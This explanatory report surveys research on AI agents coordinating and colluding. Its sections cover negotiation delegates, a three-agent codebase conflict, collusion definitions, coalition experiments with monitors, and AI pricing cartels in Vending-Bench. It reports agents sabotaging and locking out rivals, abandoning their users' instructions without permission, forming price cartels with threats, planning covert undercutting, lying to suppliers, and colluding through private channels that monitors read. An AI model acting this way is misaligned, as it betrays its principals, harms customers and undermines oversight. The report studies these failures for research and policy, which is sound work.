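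Players who used delegates did not seem to profit at others' expense. In games where delegates were available, players who never used one to make an offer averaged 21.8% of the possible total, and those who did averaged 20.1%. Players without AI in the earlier study averaged 17.9%. Good negotiators may have preferred to play for themselves, which may explain part of the non-users' success. Zhu and colleagues point out that non-users in the advisor games gained nothing, although players there completed about as many valuable AI-proposed trades as in the delegate games.

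The same model probably achieved less as an advisor because people changed or ignored its suggestions. They altered 29% of the offers they had asked it for, and more often made the trade smaller than larger. They also spent about ten of their 60 seconds per turn waiting for the model, which may have put advisors and coaches at a disadvantage.

Even so, 44% of participants said they would choose the advisor for another game, and only 19% the delegate. Many who preferred the advisor liked keeping control. The experiment did not include a shared coordinator, so it cannot show whether one would have done better. But people who are reluctant to let their own agent make a few chip trades may be even less willing to let a shared agent decide for them.

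### Three agents and one codebase

Separate agents can do much more harm than wasting a budget when their instructions conflict. In the codebase fight mentioned earlier, Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to convert the same Python program, each into a different language. At first, none had any information about the others. Anthropic ran this test 120 times for each model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

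Every model tested quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage their work and protect its own. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. In other runs, all but one agent gave up. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or never reached a settlement.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. A truce required all three agents to agree on how to end the conflict, even if they had behaved badly before then. In some runs, a Mythos agent locked out the others and later restored their access. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster, so the high truce rate does not mean greater ability alone makes agents peaceful.

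In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held the performance contest described earlier to decide which of them would control the codebase. The agent working in Rust expected to win and looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured it. The losing agents kept their word and abandoned their users' instructions.

Suppose each of the three users gains 10 if their own language wins, 4 if another language wins and 0 if the fight goes on. A fair contest gives each user an expected gain of (10 + 4 + 4)/3 = 6. Even if Rust has an 80% chance of winning and the other two languages have 10% each, the users who want those languages can each expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Everyone does better by agreeing to the contest than by fighting, but the contest can work only if the losers accept the result.

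But the agents could have stopped and asked their users. A rewrite can usually wait a few hours for an answer. A user might also have wanted the language Go because their staff already knew it, and a speed test would miss that. The truce was a reasonable compromise, but giving up the user's goal without permission was disloyal. The agents could instead have run the contest as planned and sent the result to their users as a recommendation. The Rust agent also acted wrongly toward the others. An advocate may propose terms that suit its client, but this one wanted its rivals to think it had chosen the measures impartially.

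### What developers tell models about loyalty

Two developers have published rules relevant to such cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, distinguishes the principals Claude acts for from everyone else in a conversation, including another person's agent. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. It should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, but it need not follow their instructions and may treat hostile ones with suspicion.

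When one Claude agent directs others, however, it counts as their principal, and they should give weight to its instructions. Anything they send back is information that the directing agent does not have to act on. An agent on a team with a lead therefore needs to know whether the lead has authority over it or is only another user's agent making a suggestion.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks instructions by their source. The company's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. A model should honour its user's requests within these limits.

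Software can make these distinctions unclear. In the group orders, the system delivered messages from other people's agents in the same form as messages from the user. A model that relied on form alone might follow instructions from another person's agent as if they came from its own user. Developers can prevent this by labelling who sent each message and whom that sender represents.

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always follow these rules, but the rules still give a basis for judging when an agent may concede.

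### When to yield, when to ask and when to refuse

An agent may yield when its user has allowed it to. Rosa said that Friday was fine, so her agent could give up her tokens without asking her again. An agent may also yield when someone with authority over a shared resource sets the priorities. If the release manager puts a fix last, the agent responsible for it can yield without being disloyal, because its user had no right to the test machine ahead of the others. It should still tell the user what happened.

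The agent should ask before giving up something the user explicitly wanted, if there is time. Nadia asked for this in her opening message because she would rather hear about a trade-off that night than discover it in the morning. If her agent raised the problem, she was scripted to tell it to keep as many tests as possible and cut the highest-numbered ones first, so the cuts would be her choice.

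Maya's assistant can likewise explain how much more Tom would lose by taking the afternoon, and let her decide. If she has already told it to accept small inconveniences to help colleagues, it can yield without asking her.

Too many questions would make delegation pointless. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should ask when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, but not check in more than necessary on simple tasks. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise describes agents filling in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. When a user cannot reply in time, an agent can choose a step that is easy to undo. In the budget task, for example, it could pause one of its user's jobs rather than cancel it and lose the job's progress.

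An agent should refuse when another agent tells it to act against its user without the authority to do so. It should also refuse if its own user tells it to sabotage or deceive others. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to refuse such tasks openly, though it may keep its reasons private, rather than do them badly while pretending to try. The same limits apply when an agent wants to improve the result for the group. Cancelling Viktor's last five runs might free tokens for more valuable work, but Nadia's agent has no right to cancel them unless he consents or whoever runs the cluster decides to.

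## Where coordination becomes collusion

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma looks good when it affects nobody else. When the two agents are rival shops choosing whether to keep prices high or undercut each other, their customers bear a cost. The table adds this cost to the shops' payoffs, measured against what customers would pay if both shops undercut.

| Prices | Shop A | Shop B | Customers | Shops' total | Everyone's total |
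|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 2 | 2 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Only A undercuts | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Both undercut | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

High prices maximize the shops' combined payoff but produce the lowest total once customers are included. If high prices cost customers only 1, that total would be higher than with undercutting, but customers would still be worse off.

Considering the harm to customers does not change the shops' incentives, so repeated play can sustain high prices just as it sustains other cooperation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that stable collusion requires a way to detect cheating and a credible punishment. Harmless cooperation also often needs both.

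### Competing definitions

A common definition of collusion has three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit at someone else's expense. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the third. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), the earlier paper dropped secrecy because open collusion also does harm, and dropped intention to avoid assuming that AI systems have intentions.

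Under their definition, a new set of strategies is weakly collusive relative to an old one if at least two agents do better under it and at least one other does worse. It is strongly collusive if both sets are also Nash equilibria. If customers count as an agent, high prices are weakly collusive relative to undercutting. They are not strongly collusive in a single round, because either shop would gain by undercutting. They can be strongly collusive in a repeated game with a high enough chance of another round, because permanent undercutting and high prices backed by punishment are then both equilibria. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) uses only the weak version, to avoid assuming that agents are rational.

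The weak version covers too much. If the shops start with high prices and then begin a price war, two customers gain and the shops lose, so the price war counts as collusion by the customers. A LessWrong forum post, *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, gives a similar example from AI safety. A monitor catches an agent trying to hack a data centre and alerts the people in charge, who shut the agent down. The monitor and the people benefit at the agent's expense, but hardly anyone would call this collusion.

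Rose and colleagues object that language models may not have coherent payoffs, and that the victim may be a company outside the system. Under their own definition, agents collude if they communicate and then take actions that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, considers harmful. Rose and colleagues would ideally also require that the communication caused the actions. But checking this would mean rerunning the interaction without the messages, which is often impossible, so they accept a correlation between the communication and the actions. They also count watching another agent's past actions as communication, so two shops that only read each other's price tags could count as communicating.

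Competition law generally distinguishes agreements from parallel conduct. If the owners of two petrol stations agree on a price, they break the law. If each owner matches the other's posted price, drivers may pay just as much, but matching prices alone is not normally illegal. This distinction lets businesses respond to their rivals, but it may leave some harm caused by software outside the law. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) models how learning agents in a financial market can keep prices above an asset's underlying value without communicating or intending to do so.

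Judging sellers by their prices alone is difficult too. *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’* (2026) warns that a regulator may struggle to distinguish a seller who is manipulating the market from one who sets prices naively. It concludes that regulation must cover both kinds of seller to keep prices competitive.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, instead measure how far a coalition takes a team from its shared objective. Let *F* be the team's score, *x*\* the choices the team would normally make, *x*ₛ the coalition's choices, and *x*₋ₛ everyone else's. A coalition of at least two agents is Δ-collusive if

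*F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*ₛ, *x*₋ₛ) ≥ Δ.

If a team normally scores 100 and two members' private plan lowers the score to 90, the plan is collusive for any threshold Δ up to 10. But two agents that claim the same job by mistake also lower the score, and the formula alone cannot distinguish a mistake from a deliberate plan. It also doesn't cover a coalition that takes rewards from its teammates without changing the total. If the team consists only of the two shops, high prices raise its score, so someone still has to decide whose payoffs to count.

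### Cost, independence and secrecy

Much of the disagreement between these definitions comes down to three questions:

- Who bears the cost?
- Did people expect the agents to act independently?
- Are the agents hiding their coordination?

Relying on only one of the answers misclassifies some cases:

| Case | Do others lose? | Independence expected? | Hidden? | Collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shops secretly fix prices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
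| Two shops openly fix prices | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A friend helps improve a business plan, and rivals lose customers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Friends plan a surprise party | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agents pool their tokens, and everyone gains | No | Yes | No | No |

A test based only on cost would condemn the friend who helped with the business plan, although most people see this as fair competition.

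The token example comes from *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), which studies systems where agents earn tokens by doing jobs for others and spend them to have their own jobs done. Members of a group that pools its tokens need to hold fewer in reserve, so they take on less outside work and leave more for everyone else. A test based only on independence would classify this pooling as collusion, even though it usually benefits all the agents, provided the designer reduces the token supply enough to prevent a crash.

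*Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines collusion as an agent failing to keep to its assigned role because of its interaction with other agents. This definition would cover the Claude agents that abandoned their users' instructions after losing the contest over a shared codebase, even though the truce may have left all three users better off than continued fighting would have.

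*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) counts coordination as collusion only if it is secret, harmful, and departs from the designer's rules, so openly fixing prices would not count. A commenter on the LessWrong post also defines collusion as a secret agreement. The post's author objects that a surprise party is secret too, but agrees that secrecy is a useful criterion for safety research. While people are more powerful than AI systems, the most dangerous coordination would have to be secret, because people could stop it if they saw it. In 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to work independently coordinated. Anderson describes this as collusion, although investigators found that the agents rarely seemed to be hiding it from people.

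Under the definition given at the start, coordination is therefore collusion only if it harms outsiders or principals and people expected the agents to act independently. Secrecy is evidence of collusion, since agents that hide an arrangement may expect someone to object, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

People can still disagree about who loses and what independence to expect. The LessWrong post compares two AI companies that agree to slow down training with technology firms that agree to spend less on research. In both cases, rivals stop competing and customers wait longer for better products. Whether the AI companies' agreement harms the public depends on how dangerous faster progress would be, which no one can determine from the agreement's structure.

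### Agents that talk about colluding

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether agents on a cooperative team would form coalitions. In one of their three simulated workplaces, each agent chooses a software task. The team gains points for completing tasks, especially urgent ones, and loses points when an agent's skills fit badly or two agents choose the same task. They compared three conditions across nineteen models:

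1. In the control condition, all the agents used one public channel.
2. In the private-channel condition, two randomly chosen agents also had a channel of their own. Their instructions were the same, and nothing suggested that they should collude.
3. In the instructed condition, the prompt also told those two agents to maximise their combined reward.

The researchers measured a coalition's gain by comparing agents' regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus its own members' average regret. GPT-5.4 also read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. On a sample of 36 transcripts, its ratings agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as an individual rater's did.

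| Change from the control condition | Private channel | Instructed coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The coalition's measured advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models when agents had a private channel. This is weak evidence of collusion, since the advantage would rise in about half the models by chance even if the channel had no effect. Across all 19 models, the private channel raised the average collusion rating of what agents said by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no real increase.

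Even the change in what the agents said may be partly innocent. A 2 on one of the rating scales means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one private message, an agent told a teammate which task it was taking and suggested they avoid duplicates, which would help the whole team. The private channel also gave the two agents an extra chance to talk, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of secrecy.

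Some models may act on such talk. GPT-4.1 Mini showed a large advantage in the first ten test setups, so Nakamura and colleagues extended its test to 50 setups. Its coalition gained an average of 2.18 points from the private channel, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call this result exploratory because they chose the model for its high early score.

Agents also made plans to collude but failed to carry them out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Coalitions of Kimi K2 agents, for example, gained little even when they could choose their tasks first, because they passed over better options. Telling a coalition to maximise its joint reward worked better than telling it to deceive and manipulate other agents.

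A coalition's power also depended on which agents were in it. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of department agents often could not. When told to benefit themselves without harming the hospital's overall performance, coalitions with the supply agent usually gained an advantage while that performance stayed near normal, so measuring it alone would not have revealed them.

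Messages can also reveal too little. In one environment that Rose and colleagues studied, agents colluded without being instructed to and put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Someone who reads only the messages may therefore mistake idle plans for harm and miss harm that the agents never discuss.

Exposing a coalition's plans can still weaken it if it relies on a private channel. In another test, GPT-5.4 Mini agents were told to collude, while a monitor running on the same model read their private messages and reported their plans to the whole team. This cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, so it would also expose harmless coordination.

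### Three borderline cases

Two rival firms use the same software component, and one firm's agent finds a flaw in it. If it tells the other firm's agent, both firms can repair their products sooner, which helps their customers and hurts only attackers. The agents should keep the flaw secret until the repair is ready, because this protects outsiders. But suppose they also agree not to warn customers for six months after the repair, so that neither firm loses sales. Each firm saves 2 units, but customers lose 10 because many of them keep using the old version. This agreement is collusion because it harms customers and removes the competitive pressure on each firm to be open.

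**Sharing prices.** Information about past prices can help customers compare shops, but it can also help shops punish undercutting. Suppose a shop undercuts and its rival finds out only after *k* rounds. With the payoffs above, the shop gains 1 in each of those rounds and loses 1 in every later round. If *δ* is the chance of another round, high prices can last when

1 + *δ* + … + *δ*ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ *δ*ᵏ + *δ*ᵏ⁺¹ + …, which simplifies to *δ*ᵏ ≥ 1/2.

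*δ* must be at least 0.5 if the rival finds out after one round, and at least 0.94 if it takes twelve. Agents that promptly exchange each shop's prices therefore make a cartel easier to sustain, while a year-old market average does little to help them catch a cheat.

Private messages about planned prices are harder to justify than public offers that bind the shop. Customers can use a public offer to plan their purchases, but they cannot use private messages, which can help shops settle on a high price. Either shop could still undercut the other in a single round, but in repeated play the messages can help them choose among the many prices they could sustain. A ban on explicit agreements may not be enough, since AI sellers in some experiments have reached high prices without instructions to collude.

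Maya's and Tom's assistants agree that Tom will take the consulting room at ten o'clock and Maya will take it at three, for a payoff of 10 to Tom and 8 to Maya. A third colleague, Priya, would get 12 from either slot. If Priya took the three o'clock slot instead of Maya, the three people's total payoff would rise from 18 to 22.

If the office books rooms first come, first served, the agreement is not collusion. Somebody has to go without a room, and nobody expected Maya's and Tom's assistants to avoid talking to each other, though it might have been better to include Priya's assistant. But suppose the office gives the slots to the people with the greatest need and asks each assistant to report its user's need separately. If Maya's and Tom's assistants agree to exaggerate so that Priya misses out, they are colluding, even if they tell her afterwards.

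### Harm without a pact

A team can harm outsiders even if none of its members form a coalition. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents using the same model on 12 tasks. In ten, the agents wrote business proposals for situations in which real companies had faced US enforcement action, such as a bank seeking more profit from loans. The other two were software tasks: recommending news articles, where false stories attracted more views, and deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

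Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. With Opus 4.5, a later model, the gap nearly disappeared on two of the three kinds of task. The table shows the team's ethics score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
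| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |

Single agents refused more of the business requests than teams did, but refusals explained only about 22% of the Opus 4.1 gap on those tasks. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap, although one scored low on ethics even alone and the other had trouble following the team's instructions.

Shen and colleagues trace the problem partly to how teams divide work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole proposal, whereas agents working alone always did. When an agent raised concerns, its teammates often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced method itself.

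Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied the causes more closely with five Claude models. On the sepsis task, the agents had to write a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which would raise the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between treating enough patients and staying within the cost limit.

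When both used Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, a team of one manager and eight programmers caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A model's results on one task, or when working alone, are therefore a poor guide to how safely its teams will behave.

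On the sepsis task, the main explanation was diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents. That figure may be too high, because the Claude model that labelled the behaviours knew each run's final result. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

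The harm in these experiments fell on patients and readers, as it falls on customers under price-fixing. But the agents were supposed to work together, and the harm did not depend on a secret plan or on some members exploiting the rest, so these failures need different remedies. Keeping sellers' agents apart can help prevent price-fixing, but it would not make any member of a software team responsible for the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats, mutual review and telling every programmer to take responsibility did not reliably solve this problem. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole team.

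## How AI sellers come to fix prices

A cartel is a group of sellers that keep prices high instead of competing. It needs an agreed price, a way to notice when a member charges less, and a punishment that makes cheating unprofitable. Sellers may keep prices high even without communicating if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Suppose three AI agents run drinks machines side by side. A drink costs each agent $1.50, and 90 people a day buy one from whichever machine is cheapest. If all three charge an agreed minimum of $2.15, each sells 30 drinks at a profit of $0.65 and earns $19.50. If one cuts its price to $2.14, it sells to all 90 buyers and earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60, while the other two earn nothing.

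Whether cheating pays depends on how the other two sellers respond. If they match the price of $2.14 the next day and nobody cuts further, each seller earns $19.20 a day from then on. The cheat gained $38.10 on the first day and gives up 30 cents a day afterwards compared with not cheating, so it stays ahead for 127 days. If the others drop to $1.50 for good, the cheat gives up $19.50 a day, so cheating does not pay if it expects at least two more days of business.

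A fast response can deter price cuts as well as a harsh one. If the others match $2.14 before the first buyer arrives, the cheat never gets its day of high sales and earns $19.20 instead of $19.50. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes could therefore keep prices high just by matching any cut.

The temptation to cheat also grows with the number of sellers, because each gives up a smaller share of the cartel's profit by cheating. With two sellers, one that cheats for a day gains about one extra day of its cartel profit. With three sellers it gains about two days' worth, and with five about four.

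### What sellers know about each other

Petrol stations post their prices where rivals can see them, but many businesses give customers private discounts. A seller whose sales fall may then not know whether a rival has secretly cut its price or demand is weak. Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed in 2016 that a cartel can solve this problem by having its members tell each other their sales, even if no one can check the reports.

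In Awaya and Krishna's model, sellers' sales tend to rise and fall together as long as they all charge the cartel price. A secret price cut weakens this link. Each seller reports its sales, and inconsistent reports can set off a price war. A seller that secretly cuts its price could lie about its sales, but it can no longer predict its rivals' reports well, so it struggles to invent a consistent figure. Awaya and Krishna proved that in some markets, sellers who talk can earn almost as much as a monopoly, while sellers who cannot talk always earn much less.

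Information can also help a cartel member cheat, as Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky showed in 2018 for cartels whose members each sell only in their home market. Suppose one member has 90 customers a day and charges $2.15 on hot days and $1.80 on cool days, which are equally common. Another member can supply those customers at a cost of $1.50 each. If it can see the first member's prices, it can undercut them by a penny and earn $57.60 on a hot day and $26.10 on a cool one, or $41.85 on average. If it cannot see them, its best plan is to charge $2.14 every day, which wins customers only on hot days and earns $28.80 on average.

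Secrecy therefore makes this kind of agreement easier to keep. Sugaya and Wolitzky offered this to explain why some real cartels hid their members' figures from one another. Reports of past sales tend to help a cartel catch cheats, but knowing a rival's current price and demand can help a cheat see where undercutting would be most profitable. A rule that increases or reduces the information AI sellers have about each other, without distinguishing between these types, could therefore raise or lower prices.

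### Learning algorithms and petrol stations

Algorithms fixed prices in simulations before language models could. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues studied sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates how much each price will earn over time and updates those estimates after every round. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and could not send messages, but they still learned to charge more than the competitive price, defined as the Nash equilibrium price for a single round. They also learned to punish a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several rounds.

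It was unclear whether the programs would fix prices in real markets, because they took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn and a competitor could exploit them. Later studies found that the result depended on details such as how much the programs experimented.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. Profit margins rose at adopting stations with local competitors but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

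Stations without competitors did not gain, though they should have if the software had only predicted demand better. This suggests that the software weakened competition. But the researchers had to infer which stations used it, and they could not tell from price data alone how the algorithms reached higher prices.

### Language models as sellers

A language model can start setting prices without any training in a particular market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether such models would keep prices high. Two agents sold competing products over many rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales, but it did not know the formula that linked prices to demand. The prompt used everyday language to set long-term profit as the goal. It did not mention cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was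 also an AI system.

The agents quickly and consistently settled on prices well above the competitive level. The size of the gap depended on a few lines of the prompt. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but with the first version, the two firms together earned almost as much as a single owner of both would have. A company could write either version without intending to fix prices.

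To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues returned a simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war, taken from another run. The agents then set substantially higher prices than they had without the replacement. Because only the reasoning changed, this is stronger evidence that reasoning affects prices than a correlation between the two would be. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price with several rounds of low prices, a response that faded over time, much as in Calvano's experiments.

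The main results held when demand was noisy, when the two firms faced different demand, and when they used different pricing agents. They also held for GPT-5.2, which is much more capable than the models in the original experiments, so better reasoning did not restore competition.

What an agent sees, and how it sets its price, can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a market in which the cheaper seller wins every customer, as in the drinks example. They compared two designs:

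- A *price-setter* read the full recent history, including its rival's prices, and chose one price each round.
- A *planner* read a summary of its past results every 25 rounds and gave a probability for each possible price. Software then drew its prices from those probabilities until the next update.

Two price-setters could keep prices high, while two planners lowered theirs towards cost. This fits the idea that a cartel needs a way to notice cheating, since the full history made a rival's price cuts easy to see. But the designs also differed in how often the model acted and what it produced, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing a rival's prices.

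Prices can also stay high while sellers constantly undercut each other. In one pairing, a price-setter charged a high price and its rival, which could not see that price, learned to charge somewhat less. The price-setter sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers and then raised it again. Both agents' prices varied but could stay above cost. An investigator who looked only for identical, stable prices would miss this pattern.

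### With and without a private channel

Anthropic placed between three and eight AI sellers in a pricing game, gave them identical wholesale costs and told each to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel to talk in, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which products each would cover. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

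Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings, and Anthropic calls this collusion too. Exact matching is weak evidence of collusion by itself, because sellers with identical costs would charge identical prices if competition drove prices down to cost. Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above cost. The explicit agreements in the version with direct communication are much clearer evidence.

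Anthropic attributes the collusion partly to similarity, because copies of one model tend to act alike. But similarity does not always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic also ran, agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards.

### More sellers and different models

If similarity makes collusion easier, a market with different models might be more competitive. The evidence is mixed. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents that valued future profits kept prices above the competitive level, while agents that cared only about the present did not. The size of the increase depended on how many patient agents were competing:

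| Patient sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

The fall between three and five sellers fits the drinks example, where each additional seller makes cheating more tempting. The rise between two and three sellers does not fit it, although three sellers took longer than two to settle on a price.

Language models paired with Q-learning programs kept prices near competitive levels for 1,000 rounds. According to the study, this was because the programs could not interpret the language models' attempts to signal cooperation. The test may also have been too short, since Q-learning is usually slow. Fish and colleagues found that their results held under some mixing of pricing agents, so mixing does not always restore competition.

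Using models from different companies may not help either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studied markets with more than two sellers and found that variety among models did not in itself reduce collusion. One seller could determine how high prices went or how stable they were. In mixed markets, DeepSeek's model took the largest share of the extra profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Their ranking by tendency to raise prices was the reverse, with GPT first and DeepSeek's model last.

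The drinks example suggests that a seller that raises its price first can lose customers until the others follow. A follower that stays slightly cheaper gains from the higher price without that loss. A company might therefore choose a model that earns more by following, even if that model would never raise prices alone. But if every company did this, no seller would raise its price first.

### Vending-Bench Arena

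In the experiments so far, sellers did little more than choose a price. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, stock the machine and deal with complaints. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can write to one another and trade, but each is scored on its own final balance.

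Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so sellers are tempted to undercut each other and can gain by agreeing on prices. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there. In a later case, Opus 4.8 agreed to coordinate with two competitors and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It afterwards noted that "the collusion held perfectly".

In one of its threats to a seller that had broken an agreement, Opus 4.8 wrote that it and another seller had far deeper reserves for a price war, and asked the recipient to restore its "benchmark prices". The message includes an agreed price, a detected price cut and a threatened punishment, which are the elements a cartel needs.

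Andon Labs then tested Claude Fable 5 in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also set up cartels with rival sellers in nine of its 12 runs in other business simulations, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form a cartel, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

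Part of the gap may come from Fable 5 sending about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Even allowing for this, its rate of emails about coordination was more than twice as high. Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished behind both competitors in the Arena.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports different behavior in newer models. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times but never took part. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, its opponents in four games, did not collude either.

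These three models refused to fix prices, but all of them lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Testing only for cartels would have given a misleading picture of how these models do business.

### Agreements that did not last

AI sellers can break an agreement quickly. In an Arena contest in July 2026, Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Japanese site TechFeed, summarising press coverage, reports that Sol proposed a minimum of $2.15 for a drink that cost $1.50 and then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and lowered its own price too.

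Opus 5's response would have made sense with the 90 daily buyers of the earlier example. If two sellers charge $2.14 and the third still charges $2.15, the two cheaper sellers earn $28.80 each, compared with $19.50 under the agreement, and the third earns nothing. Once one seller has cheated, another can therefore earn more by matching the lower price than by keeping to the agreement, even before it considers punishment.

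Sol then asked the simulated management to penalise Opus 5. Agents could report one another, but management never intervened. Opus 5 suggested that each seller stock different products, but refused to agree to another minimum price because doing so might break the Sherman Act, an American competition law that also forbids rivals from dividing up a market. Opus 5 later offered a truce while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting on its most profitable products.

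Andon Labs counted 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week. The counts measure how reliably the agents kept their agreements with each other, not how much they harmed customers. A model that never breaks an agreement might have refused to fix prices, or it might have agreed to fix them and kept to the agreement. Customers gain when a seller breaks a price-fixing agreement by charging less.

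Sol finished the contest with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5's record score, an average of $11,182, came from five runs in which it had no competitors, so it does not show that making or breaking truces was profitable. Some press reports give a different impression, such as TechRepublic's, which mentions the record and the broken truces in the same sentence.

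### Other explanations for high prices

A seller may charge too much because it has not learned that a lower price would earn more. Opus 4.8 did this in the Arena when it priced a Coke well above its competitors' prices and kept that price after sales stopped, reasoning about "premium positioning". Nobody had agreed to that price, and it mostly hurt Opus 4.8.

Simple learning algorithms can look collusive for a similar reason. When Bichler and colleagues let algorithms that learned only from their own profits compete, most needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. Algorithms that could calculate what every other price would have earned got there within 10,000 rounds. A researcher who stopped the slower algorithms early might have mistaken incomplete learning for collusion. But one algorithm, UCB, still kept prices near the maximum after 10 million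 rounds against a copy of itself.

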